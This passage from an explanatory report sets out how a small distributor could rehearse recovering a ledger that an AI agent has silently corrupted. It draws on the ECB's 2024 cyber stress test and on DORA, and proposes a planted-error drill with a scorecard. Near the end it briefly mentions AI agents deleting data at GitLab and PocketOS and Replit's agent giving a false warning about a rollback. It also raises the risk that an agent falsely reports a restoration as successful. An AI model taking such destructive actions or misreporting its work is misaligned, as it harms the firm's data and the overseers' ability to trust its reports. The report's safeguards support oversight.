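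The results for the other 81 therefore rest on what the banks wrote about themselves. McCaul (2024), a member of the ECB's Supervisory Board, adds in the presentation *Cyber risk* that the exercise did not run in real time. Banks reported how they would respond, so a delay like the one at GitLab, where slow disks held up everything, could easily go unnoticed.

The ECB concluded that banks had response and recovery plans but needed to improve them. It wanted the plans to cover a wider range of scenarios, and the banks to meet their own recovery objectives, understand their dependence on outside suppliers and estimate their losses properly. Banks also had to strengthen their backup measures, according to The Star's *ECB's cyber security test shows 'room for improvement' for banks* (2024). The ECB gave each bank its own findings with deadlines but published only overall conclusions, which don't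 include how many of the 28 recovered within their targets.

The test did lead banks to spend more on cybersecurity. In *Cyber risk and bank supervision*, Abidi, Gambacorta and colleagues used confidential data on the 109 banks and found that cybersecurity investment rose by about 45% after the ECB announced the test in March 2023. This is a simple before-and-after comparison, and some of the rise may be due to DORA, a law the EU had adopted only three months before the announcement. More convincingly, banks that had been spending less than their risks and finances would predict raised their investment by about 81% relative to the rest. According to the working paper behind the article, *Disciplining digital risk* (2026), the underspending banks that received less attention from supervisors changed their investment little.

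The higher spending suggests that people prepare better when they expect close scrutiny, though the study did not measure whether banks could restore their data. The distributor has no such supervisor, but it could ask its auditor to watch a drill.

Later reviews have kept finding problems. The ECB's *Aggregated results of the 2025 SREP* (2025), which summarizes its annual review of banks, lists weaknesses in IT business continuity among the reasons for the measures the ECB imposed. In July 2026, Buch, the chair of the ECB's Supervisory Board, sent banks a letter, *Addressing AI-enabled cybersecurity threats* (2026), telling them to fix any problems still open from the 2024 test without delay. Each bank had to submit an action plan by 31 October. Walker (2026), in *ECB finds cyber and ICT weaknesses at most EU banks*, reports that the latest review found deficiencies at 92% of lenders. That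 figure covers all cyber and IT weaknesses, not only problems with restoration.

Tuominen (2024), in *Enhancing banks' resilience against cyber threats*, wrote that the ECB would like to run similar exercises. Buch's letter suggests that banks practise for fast, large-scale attacks, ransomware, and disruption at a supplier or cloud company. All of these involve an attack or an outage. The Bank of England's 2022 test came closer to an agent's error because its scenario involved corrupted payment data. A firm that wants to rehearse for an agent that quietly writes wrong entries with valid credentials will probably have to design the exercise itself.

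### A drill for silent corruption

The drill needs a person who plants the errors and takes no part in the search. At the distributor, an accountant could do this, and a technician could prepare the machines.

1. **Copy the data.** The technician loads the production copy from four weeks ago onto a separate machine that cannot reach the bank, the mail system or any supplier. GitLab took a similar precaution with its test system by removing the links that notify outside programs of changes.
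2. **Plant the errors.** The accountant writes a sealed list of 20 plausible errors, such as a merger of two similar suppliers, invoices posted twice and changed payment terms. A program makes the changes through the agent's own account at ordinary hours, so that neither the account nor the time gives them away.
3. **Let normal work continue.** The program feeds the next four weeks of real invoices and payments through the accounting software, while the system makes its nightly copies. It must not simply replay the database log, because that would write the original, correct results and the errors would never spread. A stand-in for the bank accepts the payment files.
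4. **Prepare the answers.** On another machine, the same four weeks run without the planted errors. The result shows what a perfect recovery would look like.
5. **Start the clock.** The team receives the first system one simulated day at a time, at 20 minutes a day, and runs its usual checks. If it has noticed nothing by day 18, the accountant phones, posing as an unpaid supplier.
6. **Compare.** When the team declares the ledger restored, a program compares it with the clean version, ignoring timestamps and automatic numbers. Every difference is an error that the team missed, a good change that it lost or a new mistake that it made.

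People look harder when they know that errors exist, so the drill will make detection seem faster than it is. A separate, unannounced test gives a more accurate figure. With the finance director's knowledge, the accountant changes the bank account of one of the fictitious suppliers in the live system and waits to see how long detection takes. The change should also set off the alarm that stops the agent, so the test checks that trigger too, though it causes one unnecessary stop.

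Afterwards, the technician wipes both machines. They hold real personal data, and one has a ledger with wrong bank accounts that somebody might mistake for a genuine copy.

### A filled-in scorecard

The results below are invented. The targets are those the distributor set for its ledger, with the eight-hour recovery time divided into three hours for the search and five for the restoration.

| Measure | Target | Result | Change to the plan |
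|---|---|---|---|
| Detection delay | 8 working days | 11 working days | Compare supplier statements weekly instead of monthly |
| Time to find the last good copy | 3 hours | 5 hours 30 minutes | Load several copies at once |
| Time to restore | 5 hours | 3 hours 30 minutes | Repeat the drill at a weekend |
| Legitimate changes lost | 50 at most | 36, all credit notes | Include credit notes in the replay |
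| Planted errors missed | 0 of 20 | 5 of 20, four of them payment terms | Add a check on payment terms |
| Outside actions left open | 0 of 9 | 2 of 9, both emails | Log the identifier and recipients of every email |

The detection delay also affects how long the firm should keep copies. The firm shouldn't replace its 20-day estimate because of one drill, but if the delay exceeds 20 days in each of several drills, that would be a reason to keep copies longer.

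Search and restoration together took nine hours, an hour over the target. The seven loads in the search took 40 minutes each, or 4 hours 40 minutes in total, and the team lost another 50 minutes to a misread result. Faster restoration would have saved little time, but more machines would shorten the search. If the team loads two copies at once, each round divides the remaining range into three parts instead of two, so five rounds are enough for the 91 possibilities (3^5 = 243). With three machines, each round divides the range into four parts, and four rounds are enough (4^4 = 256). That cuts the loading time to 2 hours 40 minutes and the total to seven hours.

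The restoration beat its target, but an extra hour of margin is not much. One of five lessons the Danish financial supervisor drew from its own exercise was that firms should make conservative assumptions about recovery time, according to Altiorem's *Cyber risk stress testing for banks*, a summary of a report on such tests. The distributor's drill took place on a weekday, with everyone in the building and a machine that a technician had prepared the day before. A real incident may begin on a Saturday, so the scorecard calls for a repeat at a weekend.

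The loss of 36 changes is within the limit of 50, but it still needs a fix because all 36 are credit notes. The firm could accept 36 random losses, but here the replay must be skipping credit notes altogether, and after a longer detection delay it would skip hundreds.

Missing five errors out of 20 suggests that the team overlooks about a quarter of errors, so if it found 12 in a real incident, there would probably be about four more. But with only 20 errors, the 95% confidence interval for the share missed runs from 9% to 49%. The type of error missed is more useful than the percentage, because four of the five were payment terms, which the distributor had no check for. Adding that check should help more than asking everyone to be more careful.

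The two open actions were emails the agent had sent to customers based on wrong balances. The team reversed or recorded all seven wrong payments because the log held the bank's reference for each. The log held no reference for the emails, and the team did not know they existed.

The accountant should plant new errors each time, including some of a type that nobody has used before. Otherwise the team gets better at finding the kinds of errors the accountant usually plants.

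### What each kind of rehearsal costs and proves

In a table-top exercise, people talk through an incident. A partial restore loads one table or one customer's data, and a full restore rebuilds the whole system. The estimates below are for the distributor, at $40 an hour.

| Rehearsal | Staff time | Cost | What it proves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Automatic nightly load | None after set-up | A little machine time | Last night's copy exists, opens and loads |
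| Table-top | 5 people for 2 hours | $400 | People know who decides, whom to call and what the supplier has promised |
| Partial restore | 6 hours | $240 | Staff have the right credentials and can put back one table |
| Full drill with planted errors | 88 hours | $3,520 | How long a recovery takes and how much it misses |

The full drill includes 16 hours for the accountant, eight for the technician and two days for a team of four. Monthly partial restores, two tabletop exercises and one full drill would cost $7,200 a year, about half the cost of retyping the 7,000 invoices from the Dale merger.

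The nightly load would have caught GitLab's empty storage on the first morning. A table-top exercise might have led someone at Atlassian to ask how staff would contact customers whose records were gone, but participants could only have guessed how long a mass restoration would take. Atlassian had regularly done partial restores, but these did not reveal the time needed either. Multiplying the time for one site by 883 would have given a poor forecast, because some of the work ran in parallel, some steps waited for others, and checking the results became a bottleneck.

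A small firm that can manage only one of these should start with the automatic load and a partial restore, because the most common faults, such as a missing file, an expired password or the wrong software version, are the easiest to find. It can then run the full drill before giving an agent wider permissions, so the results can inform that decision.

### Testing duties under DORA

Article 11 of DORA requires financial firms in the European Union to test their continuity plans and their response and recovery plans at least once a year, and again after substantive changes to systems that support critical or important functions. Changes can break backups, as at GitLab, where the dumps failed because of a mismatch between software versions. Giving an agent permission to write to the ledger is arguably a substantive change, although the law doesn't mention AI agents in this context.

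All but the smallest firms must include cyberattacks and switchovers between their main systems and their backups or spare capacity in their test scenarios. Switching to a replica is a good way to test recovery from a broken server, but not from silent corruption. A bank could therefore practise every scenario the article names without learning whether it can find a misdirected account number.

Article 12 requires periodic tests of backups. It also requires firms recovering from an incident to check the data, including through reconciliation, and to make the same checks when they rebuild records using data from outside parties. The comparison with the clean version at the end of the drill tests whether those checks work. Article 24 requires independent people to carry out the tests. They may be employees, so a bank could probably use an accountant from outside the recovery team.

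The largest firms also face threat-led penetration tests, in which specialists imitate real attackers on live systems. According to McCaul's presentation, these tests take place at least every three years. They show whether an intruder can get in and whether anyone notices, but a firm can do well in them without loading a backup.

In her letter, Buch asks banks to have regularly tested backup, restoration and recovery arrangements in line with DORA. The letter also extends the deadline for an annual IT questionnaire from September 2026 to February 2027 so that banks can concentrate on the more urgent work.

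### Using an AI agent to run the restoration

An agent could work through a restoration at night, read unfamiliar error messages and keep notes on each step. The closest measured results, from tests by Perera and colleagues and by Zhu and colleagues, are mixed. Both teams studied half-finished tasks, which are much smaller than repairing a ledger with weeks of good work added after the damage.

The longer a procedure is, the more likely an agent is to make a mistake somewhere in it. If an agent carries out each step correctly 99% of the time and nobody checks its work along the way, it has a 49% chance of completing Atlassian's first method, which has about 70 steps, without a mistake. For a method with 30 steps, the chance is 74%. Shortening the procedure and checking each step therefore help whoever does the work. A script can do a step more reliably than an agent can if the step is the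 same every time.

Restoration is also a bad time to give anyone broad permissions. The deletions at GitLab and PocketOS both followed a wrong guess during an attempt to fix something else. An agent that runs restorations should only be able to read the backups and write to an isolated machine. With that access, it can find the last good copy, load it and propose corrections. A person should then approve the result, and a tested script should put it into service using credentials the agent has never held.

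The agent that checks the restored table should also run on a different model from the agent that caused the damage. A model that mistook the two Dales for duplicates in March may well make the same mistake again and report one of the two suppliers as an error.

The distributor can measure all this with its own drill by giving the agent the damaged system, filling in the same scorecard and comparing the result with the human team's. The people can manage perhaps one full drill a year, but the agent can repeat it every night with new planted errors, as long as a program generates them. Ten restorations in a row without a mistake would still be consistent with a failure rate of up to 26%. The distributor would need 59 in a row to show, with 95% confidence, that the rate is below 5%.

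The score has to come from comparing the restored ledger with the clean version, not from the agent's own report. If an agent wrongly reported success, staff would reopen a ledger that was still corrupted, which would do more harm than the false warning Replit's agent gave about the rollback.
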